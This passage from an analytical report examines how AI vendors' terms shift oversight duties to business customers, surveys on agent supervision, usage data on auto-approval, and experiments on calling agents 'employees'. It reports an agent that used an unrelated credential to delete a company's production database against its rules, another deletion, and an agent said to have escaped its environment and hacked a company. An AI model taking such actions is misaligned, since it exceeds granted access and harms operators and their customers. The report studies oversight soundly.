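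Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* warn that beta products "may not be suitable for production use", and Anthropic takes no responsibility for a customer's reliance on them. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services. A firm that uses a preview feature to manage payments therefore gives up most of the little protection it had, and the only notice may be a small label next to the product's name.

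Both developers do promise to defend paying customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's promise about outputs lapses if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features, so the contract already rewards customers for keeping safeguards switched on. Its section on agents has no similar term, but OpenAI could add one, such as a higher liability cap for customers who keep approvals on for large payments.

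Under the federal terms, a customer that breaks the usage policy may also have to defend Anthropic against the resulting lawsuit, though the clause does not apply to many federal agencies. The school terms contain the same obligation, so a private school that let Claude expel a student without qualified review could have to pay for Anthropic's defense if the student sued the company.

### Manuals and safety reports

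The manuals describe the controls customers can use. OpenAI writes its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) for the administrators who run a company's account. In September OpenAI introduced team tasks, which run on a schedule or in response to an event, using tools the company has approved. Authorised teammates "can review results" and update the instructions. In its notes on voice control, OpenAI tells users to review on screen any action that needs their approval. In October it let administrators set access to plugins by role, and reminded them that existing approval requirements still apply.

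All of this helps an administrator who already knows what approvals to require. OpenAI explains that colleagues can review the results of team tasks, but it doesn't explain how often they should do so or what they should look for in a weekly update that has had no problems for three months.

The defaults in the notes are more cautious than a reader of the launch pages might expect. For Enterprise customers, publishing a website to the public is off by default, and so is letting such sites use employees' connected apps. Administrators had to switch on one new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, before employees could use it. But access to ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word was on by default from 1 October. OpenAI generally seems to leave features that expose company data off and turn ordinary productivity features on, although dots, which are on by default for Enterprise customers, don't fit this pattern very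 well.

OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* offers ordinary employees tips such as "Keep a human in the loop for important work". It also says that at work, the company's rules come first. That advice is sensible but can be circular, because the company, like the kitchen-fittings firm, may have adapted its policy from the vendor's template.

When developers release a new model, they publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, that describes how the model behaved in tests, including tests of unwanted actions. In its federal terms, Anthropic warrants that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate in accordance with" the relevant model cards. The school terms contain no such promise.

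Anthropic's warranty is weaker than it first appears. It covers how Anthropic built the product and what it intended, so a buyer could not easily use it to complain about one wrong payment. It could even work against the buyer, because if a card discloses that a model occasionally acts without permission, an agent that does so is behaving as described. OpenAI's 2025 agreement contains a firmer warranty that the services will conform "in all material respects" with their documentation. If the manual describes an agent that stops for approval before it sends an email, the customer has a basis for complaint when the agent sends one without stopping, but probably not when it stops as described and the email is wrong.

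A system card can help a finance manager decide which permissions to withhold from an agent, but it is less useful for deciding how many invoices to read. Suppose a card reported that a model deleted files nobody had asked it to delete in two of every 1,000 test runs. The manager could reasonably decide that the agent should not have permission to delete anything. She could not conclude that 0.2% of her own jobs would end that way, because her files, instructions and software differ from the test's. To decide how many invoices to read, she would need a count of errors on her own invoices.

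### Three products and their small print

In both its promotion and its terms for dots, OpenAI says that the customer sets the limits and the agent works within them. The launch page presents this control as a benefit. A customer who reads "You're always in control" there could easily think they need to step in only when something goes wrong. Under the terms, however, control is ongoing work, because the customer has to draft instructions, monitor accounts and review communications. The amount to review grows as a dot does more without being asked.

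There is a different kind of gap with Presence, which OpenAI promotes partly on the share of calls it resolves without human assistance. The usage policy does not prevent Presence from handling a question about opening hours or a forgotten password alone. But if an insurer let Presence refuse claims over the phone, the policy would require a person to review the refusals, so those calls could not accurately be counted as resolved without human assistance. An insurer that adopted OpenAI's own figure of 75% as its target might therefore be unable to reach it without breaking the policy.

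The sharpest contrast is in Anthropic's material. Its agents report printed Alex Holt's advice to trust intelligent systems "with consequential decisions", but Anthropic's policy requires customers to have a qualified reviewer when the decision is about somebody's job, loan, home or medical treatment. Holt may have meant other decisions, such as how much stock to order. The report's passage on trust doesn't make that distinction, so a reader would have to know the policy to make it.

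By contrast, Anthropic's customer stories about Claude Code are consistent with its contract. The terms leave customers to decide where human review is appropriate, and the engineers at Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health had each done so. The federal and school terms also help to produce such stories, because customers agree to consider in good faith any request for joint marketing or for a public quote from an executive about why they use the product. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, however, bars either side from publicising the relationship without written permission.

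These documents probably reach different people. In a fairly large company, the director sees the launch and the customer story, a lawyer or purchasing manager sees the contract, an administrator sees the release notes, and the clerk sees a button marked "approve". Nobody has to read both the promises about delegation and the conditions attached to them. A firm of 250 people may not even have a lawyer to read the contract. A business can accept OpenAI's agreement by clicking a button or using the service, so a company could take on a duty of oversight that none of its employees has read about.

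Businesses also have to keep up with changes to vendors' terms and policies. OpenAI's service terms and usage policies and Anthropic's usage policy all changed between 12 and 20 November 2026. A firm that based its internal rules on the vendors' policies in October would have needed to recheck those rules before December. Keeping up is easier for federal buyers, because Anthropic's usage policy updates generally don't apply to them until the next order.

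### Ordinary layering, or a burden moved to the customer?

The developers can reasonably argue that this is normal. Companies have always advertised the benefits and put the conditions in the contract, and business buyers know it. OpenAI also cannot know what a wrong invoice costs a particular manufacturer, or whether a dot is ordering printer paper or prescription drugs. The customer does know, so it makes sense to ask the customer to match the oversight to the task. A single rule, such as requiring a person to approve every action, would be useless to most customers. OpenAI describes its usage policies as "a reasonable bar" and adds that they do not replace legal or professional duties.

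Critics reply that users take on the risk and get very little in return. Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers of AI agents to accept duties towards the people they serve, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. It found that all four developers shifted the risk of relying on outputs and of actions taken to the user, without expressly accepting any duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no material difference. Some developers go further in their business contracts. OpenAI's agreement of 1 January 2026 states that it and the customer are "not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors".

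That last clause is standard in commercial contracts and concerns the two companies, not the software, so it would be unfair to read it as OpenAI disowning its "AI coworkers". The project's main comparison also covers consumers, who generally have more legal protection than firms, and it predates the launch of dots. But its central complaint still applies to the newer terms, because OpenAI's section on agents lists several duties for the customer and none for OpenAI.

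The stronger objection is that a business would expect to answer for an agent in its own accounts department but lacks the information to judge how much oversight is "appropriate". The developer has tested the model and seen thousands of customers use it, while the finance manager has a launch page with few error rates, a contract that disclaims accuracy, and a safety report about tasks other than hers. She would learn more from a trial on her own invoices, but there is no suggestion of one in OpenAI's clause on oversight.

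Loyal Agents proposes that providers voluntarily accept defined duties, including a duty to confirm. It notes that a company selling an agent built on somebody else's model can promise this in its own contract even if the model's developer won't. For instance, the vendor of the invoice agent could promise that no payment will go to a new bank account without a person's approval, and promise to cover the loss if one does.

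## How closely do businesses supervise their agents, and is that changing?

The contracts mostly leave customers to decide how much oversight an agent needs. Most evidence of what they decide comes from surveys in which managers describe what their firms allow or plan. Usage records are better evidence of behaviour, but vendors hold them and they cover few products. The surveys suggest that firms grew more cautious in the summer of 2026. The best usage records come from the previous winter and mostly cover programmers, who approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience.

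### The drop between July and August

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its readers and panel members about agents in June, July and August 2026. It asked whether their organisations allowed certain changes to production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on, based on automated tests and without human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that said they already allowed this or were building systems to permit it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*.

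A firm would count towards the 56% if it let an agent correct spelling on its help pages without review, even if a person approved everything else. The figure combines the 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes in August, only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were still building towards it.

| VentureBeat's respondents | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed production changes, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
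| The same, among final purchasing decision-makers | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Expect human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment | 31% | 30% |
| Use OpenAI's own evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |

The first three rows cover only organisations with autonomous agents. VentureBeat drew each month's respondents from a separate, self-selected group. The August group had 140 people, about 118 of them at organisations with agents, and even a random sample of 118 could be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. That difference can't explain the drop, because in both months decision-makers were more willing than respondents as a whole to go without review, so having more of them in August should have raised the figure.

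The last row is more worrying because companies rarely adopt a testing product so fast that its use nearly doubles in a month. The August group probably contained different kinds of firms. Plumb reports that the rise in firms keeping human approval was statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance, not for who chose to answer.

July may also have been a peak. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* gives a June figure of 66%. If that figure included organisations without agents, the August equivalent would be 47%. Some real increase in caution seems likely, but the 19-point difference is weak evidence of it.

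It is also unclear how much the caution has affected budgets. The share of firms expecting human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment hardly changed. A firm could keep its current reviewers without spending more, but if its agents produce more work each month, those reviewers will have less time for each item.

### Small tasks, and people somewhere in the process

Other surveys suggest that many firms control agents by limiting the tasks they assign them. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders for a study sponsored by Amazon Web Services and the automation software company Workato. It found that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to handle core business processes*). Another 43% trusted agents only with limited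 or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes. Only 9% of the organisations had fully deployed agents, which means many respondents were judging technology their firm was still trying out. The 6% is compatible with VentureBeat's much higher figures, because a firm can let an agent release a minor software fix and still not trust it to run payroll.

The IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research reported a similar pattern among 500 large organisations earlier in 2026. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells help with deploying AI, so it has some interest in finding that companies have made little progress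 on their own.

The most detailed account of working agents comes from a study led by Melissa Pan, with researchers from universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. About 68% of the agents in use ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% fewer than five, according to The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*. Around 80% of the agents the researchers analysed followed a fixed path. An insurance agent, for example, would always check coverage, then medical necessity, then risks.

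Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of teams relied on "human-in-the-loop evaluation". In this study, the phrase means only that people help judge how well the agent performs. Typically, a second model scores each response and a person steps in when the score is low. If the second model wrongly scores a bad response highly, no one looks at that response.

These teams kept their agents simple because they could not make them reliable enough. In *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption*, dbreunig (2025) wrote that developers "dial down their agent ambitions". If that is right, the teams learned caution from their own trials and stayed cautious while vendors were advertising far more autonomy. But the study dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. In June 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published a survey of 1,100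 technology professionals in 177 countries. Agent use had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security, according to Salivio (2026) in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*.

By November, the volume of work had become a problem for reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Half said each developer had been opening at least 25% more pull requests since adopting AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Teams at 47% of respondents' organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 14% had clear review standards and applied them consistently.

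The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if managers believe that human reviewers can't keep up. The 47% figure also doesn't show how many of those organisations have a person read the code afterwards. Still, the answers suggest how oversight norms could loosen even if managers ignored AI developers' slogans. When agents write more code than people can read, a firm has to slow the agents down, hire more reviewers or read a smaller share of the code.

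Many managers seem aware of the problem. In another November survey, of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half said their AI could act on its own and 87% said their controls needed to work better (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But an AI that "can act on its own" might file a meeting note or pay an invoice, so it is hard to tell from the first figure how closely businesses supervise their AI.

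Repeated surveys by a regulator can track change better than a one-off survey sponsored by a vendor. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of AI in British finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) describes the sector's growing dependence on AI. But finance is heavily regulated, so it is a poor place to look for an effect of vendors' messages.

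### What the usage records show

A survey respondent may not know what colleagues do when a permission prompt appears. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models. The most detailed records came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session.

In one study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops.

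Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners inspect each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, their supervision is better targeted because harmless commands no longer take up their attention. Anthropic's records of its own staff fit this account. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

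The same numbers could also result from users becoming less careful. An experienced user may switch on auto-approval because the prompts are tiresome, then interrupt only when the agent is obviously stuck. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses these records alongside a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. That rate could mean either that nearly all the agent's requests were sound or that people had stopped reading them.

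The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. In Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experts also interrupt more often per turn than beginners, but could interrupt less often per minute if their turns are longer. If a beginner's turns averaged one minute and an expert's three, the beginner would interrupt once in every 20 minutes of the agent's work and the expert once in every 33.

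The comparison also mixes the effect of experience with differences between people. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start, while more cautious users may have quit earlier. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default then, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they had wanted all along.

Anthropic did not measure how many of the agent's mistakes each group caught, so it is unclear which of the two readings is right. A firm could test this by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many its own beginners and experienced users catch.

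Outside Claude Code, the study covered nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made through Anthropic's API. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved where mistakes would probably be harder to spot. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures as upper limits. But customers may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

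### Should a person have to approve every action?

Based on the study, Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

The argument against requiring human approval for every action is strong, and Baum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without any usage data. But the evidence for monitoring agents instead is thin. The records show that experienced programmers move towards monitoring, but not that it works as well. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release. People can't test a payment in the same way before it takes effect.

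A narrower rule that required approval only for irreversible actions might avoid much of the friction. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so a person would have to approve about eight in every thousand. But a person or program would first have to identify which actions are irreversible.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It argues in the study that models can handle more autonomy than customers give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". This argument is itself a message about delegation. Anthropic supports it partly with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That rate is too low to justify a finance manager no longer checking the work. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimate and its own session times are not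 directly comparable.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by the company of the same name, and it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud host Railway. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

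The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. It searched for another credential and found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the Railway account. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the credential problem. The volume held the live database, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, seemed to erase the recent backups too.

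Several protections failed at once. Crane had given the agent written safety rules, on top of Cursor's own instructions to the model. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" and admitted breaking the principles it had been given. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. However, git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the quoted rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. The token allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway's API also carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

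Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it was not, a permission prompt might have helped, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete" and the task did not call for deleting anything. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters and did not show that it was the live database. Someone who had already approved dozens of commands that afternoon could easily have approved this one too.

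The incident mostly harmed people who had never chosen to use an agent. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored an old backup and spent the day rebuilding three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday.

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop actions harmful to production systems, and that he had followed vendors' advice to use the most capable model and set explicit rules. He accused Railway of offering tokens without limits and encouraging customers to connect agents to the same system.

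Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. In the company's longer account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but acknowledged that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through its API and promised to make the choice of token clearer. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either.

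The contracts would make PocketOS responsible for the agent's access, and Crane left a powerful token where the agent could find it. But he says he did not know how powerful the token was, and telling him to supervise the agent more closely would not have corrected that.

### Messages, experience or incidents?

Incidents are the most obvious explanation for the caution firms reported in August, but so far only the timing connects the two. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, Business Standard reported that fear of rogue agents had led firms to restrict what agents could do and which systems they could reach. However, the PocketOS deletion was also widely known, with more than 6.8 million views of Crane's post within days, and VentureBeat's figure still rose between June and July.

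A firm's own bad experiences don't reliably lead it to add human checks either. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in its July survey, firms that had relied on a misleading test result were the most likely to be removing people from the loop. This may be weak evidence about how firms learn, because enthusiasm for automation could produce both the failures and the plans for less review. A firm that lets agents release a hundred changes a week has many more chances to be misled by a test result than one that allows two.

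Some firms respond to an incident by limiting the damage an agent can do, without watching it more closely. Railway delayed deletions. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, lost a production database to a Claude Code agent in March and afterwards added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. Grigorev admitted having "over-relied" on the agent, but none of these measures changed it, as Chandler (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Crane still planned to use AI every day. A survey only about human approval would not capture most of what these people learned.

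The clearest pattern is with experience, as auto-approval in Claude Code rose gradually with the number of sessions. But Anthropic's records cover individuals, mostly programmers, and a firm's written policy may not follow its programmers' habits.

Fewer of VentureBeat's respondents were willing to do without human review in August, even though OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Work and Presence in July. Amodei's call for a slowdown can't have caused this change, because it came in September. The shift towards caution might still have been larger without vendors' promotional messages, and Plumb says explicitly that the data does not establish a cause.

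Crane gave the most direct testimony about a vendor's message when he told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." His account needs some discounting, because he had already contacted lawyers and had good reason to stress what the vendors had promised. But he describes relying on a promise of safety. A firm may relax its checking when a vendor says the guardrails will work, so a study that looked only for the effect of slogans about autonomy could miss this.

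## Does calling an agent an employee change how carefully people check it?

OpenAI invites businesses to "hire" AI coworkers, and some businesses now give their agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language affects how well managers check an agent's work. Across all the managers in their experiment, the language made no statistically significant difference. But at firms that already listed agents on their charts, managers who thought an AI "employee" had drafted the documents they were checking caught fewer errors, asked for a second review more often and took less personal responsibility.

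### The same documents with three different authors

Emma Wiles, of Boston University, ran the study with three researchers from the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a chart of who does what.

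About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and the researchers kept the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the manager had used an AI tool to write the drafts, that ALEX-3 ("your AI employee") had written them, or that a human employee called Alex had.

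The table adds each estimated effect to the average for the AI-tool group.

| Result | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, all managers | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Errors caught, firms with agents on the chart | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for another review, all managers | 46% | 48% | 45% |
| Asked for another review, firms with agents on the chart | 50% | 72% | 36% |
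| Responsibility managers gave themselves, all managers | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves, firms with agents on the chart | 51% | 42% | 57% |

The average effect on errors caught was close to zero, with a margin of about four percentage points either way. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Wiles and colleagues also asked what authority a firm should give an assistant like this one. This question is their experiment's closest measure of an oversight norm, because it concerns what the agent may do without a person. In the AI-tool group, 43% would let it make at least some decisions alone. The share was less than six points higher with the employee label, a difference that could easily be chance. The label did raise the share of managers who were comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, from 58% to 69%.

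The three stories differed in more than the label. The manager had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might check a new tool more closely than a familiar one, whatever it was called. The human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check Alex's work any less, so length of service probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a manager may not learn the same things from six months with a person as from six months with software.

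### Firms that put agents on the chart

If 23% of the final sample came from firms with agents on their organization charts, the results for those firms rest on about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. When the AI was labeled an employee, the share of errors these people caught fell by seven percentage points. They also assigned themselves nine points less of the responsibility for the documents and the AI system eight points more.

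Wiles explained the shift with a comparison quoted in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to believe that Steve made it, even though nobody can discipline a spreadsheet. A manager interviewed for the study similarly said of an AI's errors, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

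The requests for a second review are harder to interpret, because nearly every manager asked for one when asking had no consequences. The researchers therefore also tied requests to reward tickets. A manager who asked gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more. At firms with agents on the organization chart, the employee label raised requests by 22 percentage points, or 44%.

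Wiles described this to HCAMag as "kicking it down the road", but it could also be good judgement. The average manager caught fewer than half of the errors under every label, so asking for help was often the right choice. At these firms, the employee label led to an estimated 17-percentage-point increase in the share of managers whose choice about asking for help matched their own performance.

Suppose the documents contain 100 errors and a second reviewer finds 37% of those the first manager misses. If the agent is called a tool, the manager catches 37 errors and asks for a second review half the time, which catches about 12 more on average, for a total of 49. If the agent is called an employee, she catches only 30 but asks for a second review 72% of the time, which catches about 19 more, again for a total of 49. The firm misses the same number of errors but pays for many more second reviews.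 If the second reviewer is also less careful with an AI employee's work and finds only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to 45.

An office has no reward tickets and may have no second reviewer. The finance manager at the kitchen-fittings firm would have to ask her own director to look at invoices.

### How much weight the smaller group can carry

The researchers assigned the labels at random and had asked about organisation charts a week earlier, so the label can't have affected who was counted in the smaller group. If the drop in errors caught isn't due to chance, the story about ALEX-3 caused it.

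But the study did not randomly assign which firms put agents on their organization charts. Firms that did so were larger and about twice as likely to present AI as a teammate. Drawing on Meyer and Rowan's work on formal structures, Wiles and colleagues think that a place on the chart makes the label credible. It may also be that firms with a relaxed attitude to checking are the ones that put software on the chart. The researchers examined daily AI use, firm size and the technology industry as alternative explanations, and none produced the same pattern, but they could not rule out every difference between the two kinds of firm.

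The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The employee label's effect on the share of errors caught was 8.6 percentage points lower at firms with agents on the chart than at other firms, and the plausible range for that gap is about 1 to 16 points. Even when no real difference exists, researchers who divide a sample in four unrelated ways have nearly a one-in-five chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual threshold. The results for errors, second reviews and responsibility all fit the researchers' theory, which makes a fluke less likely. But these results all come from the same 190 or so people, and those for responsibility pass only a looser statistical test.

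The public record doesn't show whether the researchers planned this comparison before they saw any data. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment on 6 January, shortly before it began. The public entry lists the three labels, the main outcomes and an expected final sample of about 790. It doesn't mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan attached to it is not public. Wiles and colleagues call the chart comparison their primary test of differences between groups, but they say only that they registered the outcomes in advance. If the plan includes the comparison, the result deserves much more confidence. Otherwise the result is promising but should be tested again, preferably on several hundred managers from firms that already list their agents.

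### Is it 16% or 18%?

Wiles and colleagues put the decline at 16% in their March 2026 draft. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues put it at 18% in their Harvard Business Review article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*.

The 16% and 18% figures probably measure different things. The 16% is the drop in F1, a combined score that rises when a reviewer catches real errors and falls when she flags things that are correct. F1 fell by about 0.07 from 0.44. The 18% may be the drop in the share of errors caught, which fell by 7.1 points from 37%, or about 19%. A small change in the analysis could explain the difference between 18% and 19%, but BCG's summary of the article does not show the calculation. HCAMag reports that a July version of the paper, with a new subtitle, still gives about 16%.

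What the article's readers were told about the sample matters more than those two points. BCG's summary attributes the 18% to "a study of more than 1,200 managers" without mentioning that the figure applies to less than a quarter of them. In *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, O'Donnell (2026) reported the 18% as a general result and used it to criticise AI companies that advertise digital colleagues. Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also described the effect as general, and added that the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs. The March draft reports no such increase in worry in the experiment. It reports only a correlation in the survey, where managers whose leaders present AI as an employee worried more.

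Some accounts were more careful. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for an MIT research initiative, reported that the overall differences were statistically insignificant, and HCAMag wrote that the label barely mattered for most managers. Renaming an agent would probably have made little difference at most of the firms in this experiment, though a finance director who had read only O'Donnell might expect it to make people start checking the agent properly.

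### Who gets the blame when something goes wrong

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies with 1,801 people, they described a two-member bank team that had made a mistake processing loans. In some versions the team had discriminated against applicants, and in one it had only put the wrong file numbers on their forms. The team paired a person with either an AI system or another person, and the story didn't show which of the two was at fault.

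Participants divided the responsibility on a 100-point scale and gave the person between 7 and 14 points more when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves on the team. In the first study, they gave themselves 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. In the study that measured this belief, it accounted for a little under half of the difference.

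Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles's experiment mainly compared an AI that managers think of as an employee with one they think of as a tool. Someone could therefore feel more responsible working with an AI than with a human colleague, and still feel less responsible once the AI has a job title.

Wiles and colleagues also included a human employee, so part of their data allows a comparison between AI and human employees. At firms without agents on the chart, managers gave themselves about 62% of the responsibility when the author was an AI employee and 56% when it was a human one, which agrees with Nyilasy and colleagues. At firms with agents on the chart, managers gave themselves less responsibility for the AI employee's work (42%) than for the human's (57%). These estimates are rough, especially for the smaller group, but they suggest that people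 may stop treating an AI as a constrained assistant once their firm has given it a formal role. Nyilasy and colleagues propose testing whether their effect reverses when an AI has broad delegated authority.

Timing may also matter. The bank stories begin after an audit has found the mistake, while Wiles's managers had just reviewed documents that nobody had yet criticised. A manager might feel that ALEX-3 is responsible for the work when she reviews it, then discover after a customer complains that everyone else thinks she is. In the bank studies, outside observers gave the human member of an AI team about 65 of the 100 points.

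None of this shows that people who feel responsible check more. Nyilasy and colleagues asked for opinions about imaginary mistakes and did not give anyone work to review. All four scenarios concern bank loans. They published their data but did not register the studies in advance.

### A "teammate" in real offices

In a Google study, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 employees from 11 teams that had added an agent to their group chats and shared documents. The agent could file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate and not just a tool.

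The employees disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a participant on another team insisted, "My teammates are humans". Some saw it as an intern or a failing apprentice.

One participant described a "bystander effect". When someone asked for help in the team chat and the agent responded, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even though the agent was not helping. This is only one person's account, but if the effect is common, an agent that takes part in conversations like a colleague could reduce human attention even if nobody had read a slogan, changed a policy or decided to trust it.

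Thinking of the agent as staff also made some people stricter. One team treated it as a new hire and confined it to low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another participant compared it to a junior employee, who starts with easy work and gets more freedom after doing it well. A third said the agent had to earn its autonomy, and a fourth felt the need to "watch its every action".

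These teams had seen the agent confidently cite outdated notes and tag a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. In Wiles's experiment, by contrast, ALEX-3 had six months of service and no record of errors. The word "employee" may therefore lead people to check more or less, depending on whether they picture a new hire or an established colleague. An experiment could test this by describing the same AI employee as one week or two years into the job.

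Qadri and colleagues had no comparison group and did not count the errors people caught. Everyone involved worked for Google, and the paper's co-authors include the agent's developers, although separate researchers ran the interviews and did not share the raw data with the developers.

The stricter teams were doing roughly what Fuller (2026) recommends in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, which is to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and people who stay responsible for oversight. This advice doesn't directly contradict the Harvard Business Review article, because Wiles and colleagues tested describing agents as employees without those management practices. Their own recommendations, to give each agent a human owner and set minimum standards of review, are compatible with Fuller's. Their experiment didn't test whether those measures would restore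 the missing seven points.

### From an employer's label to a vendor's message

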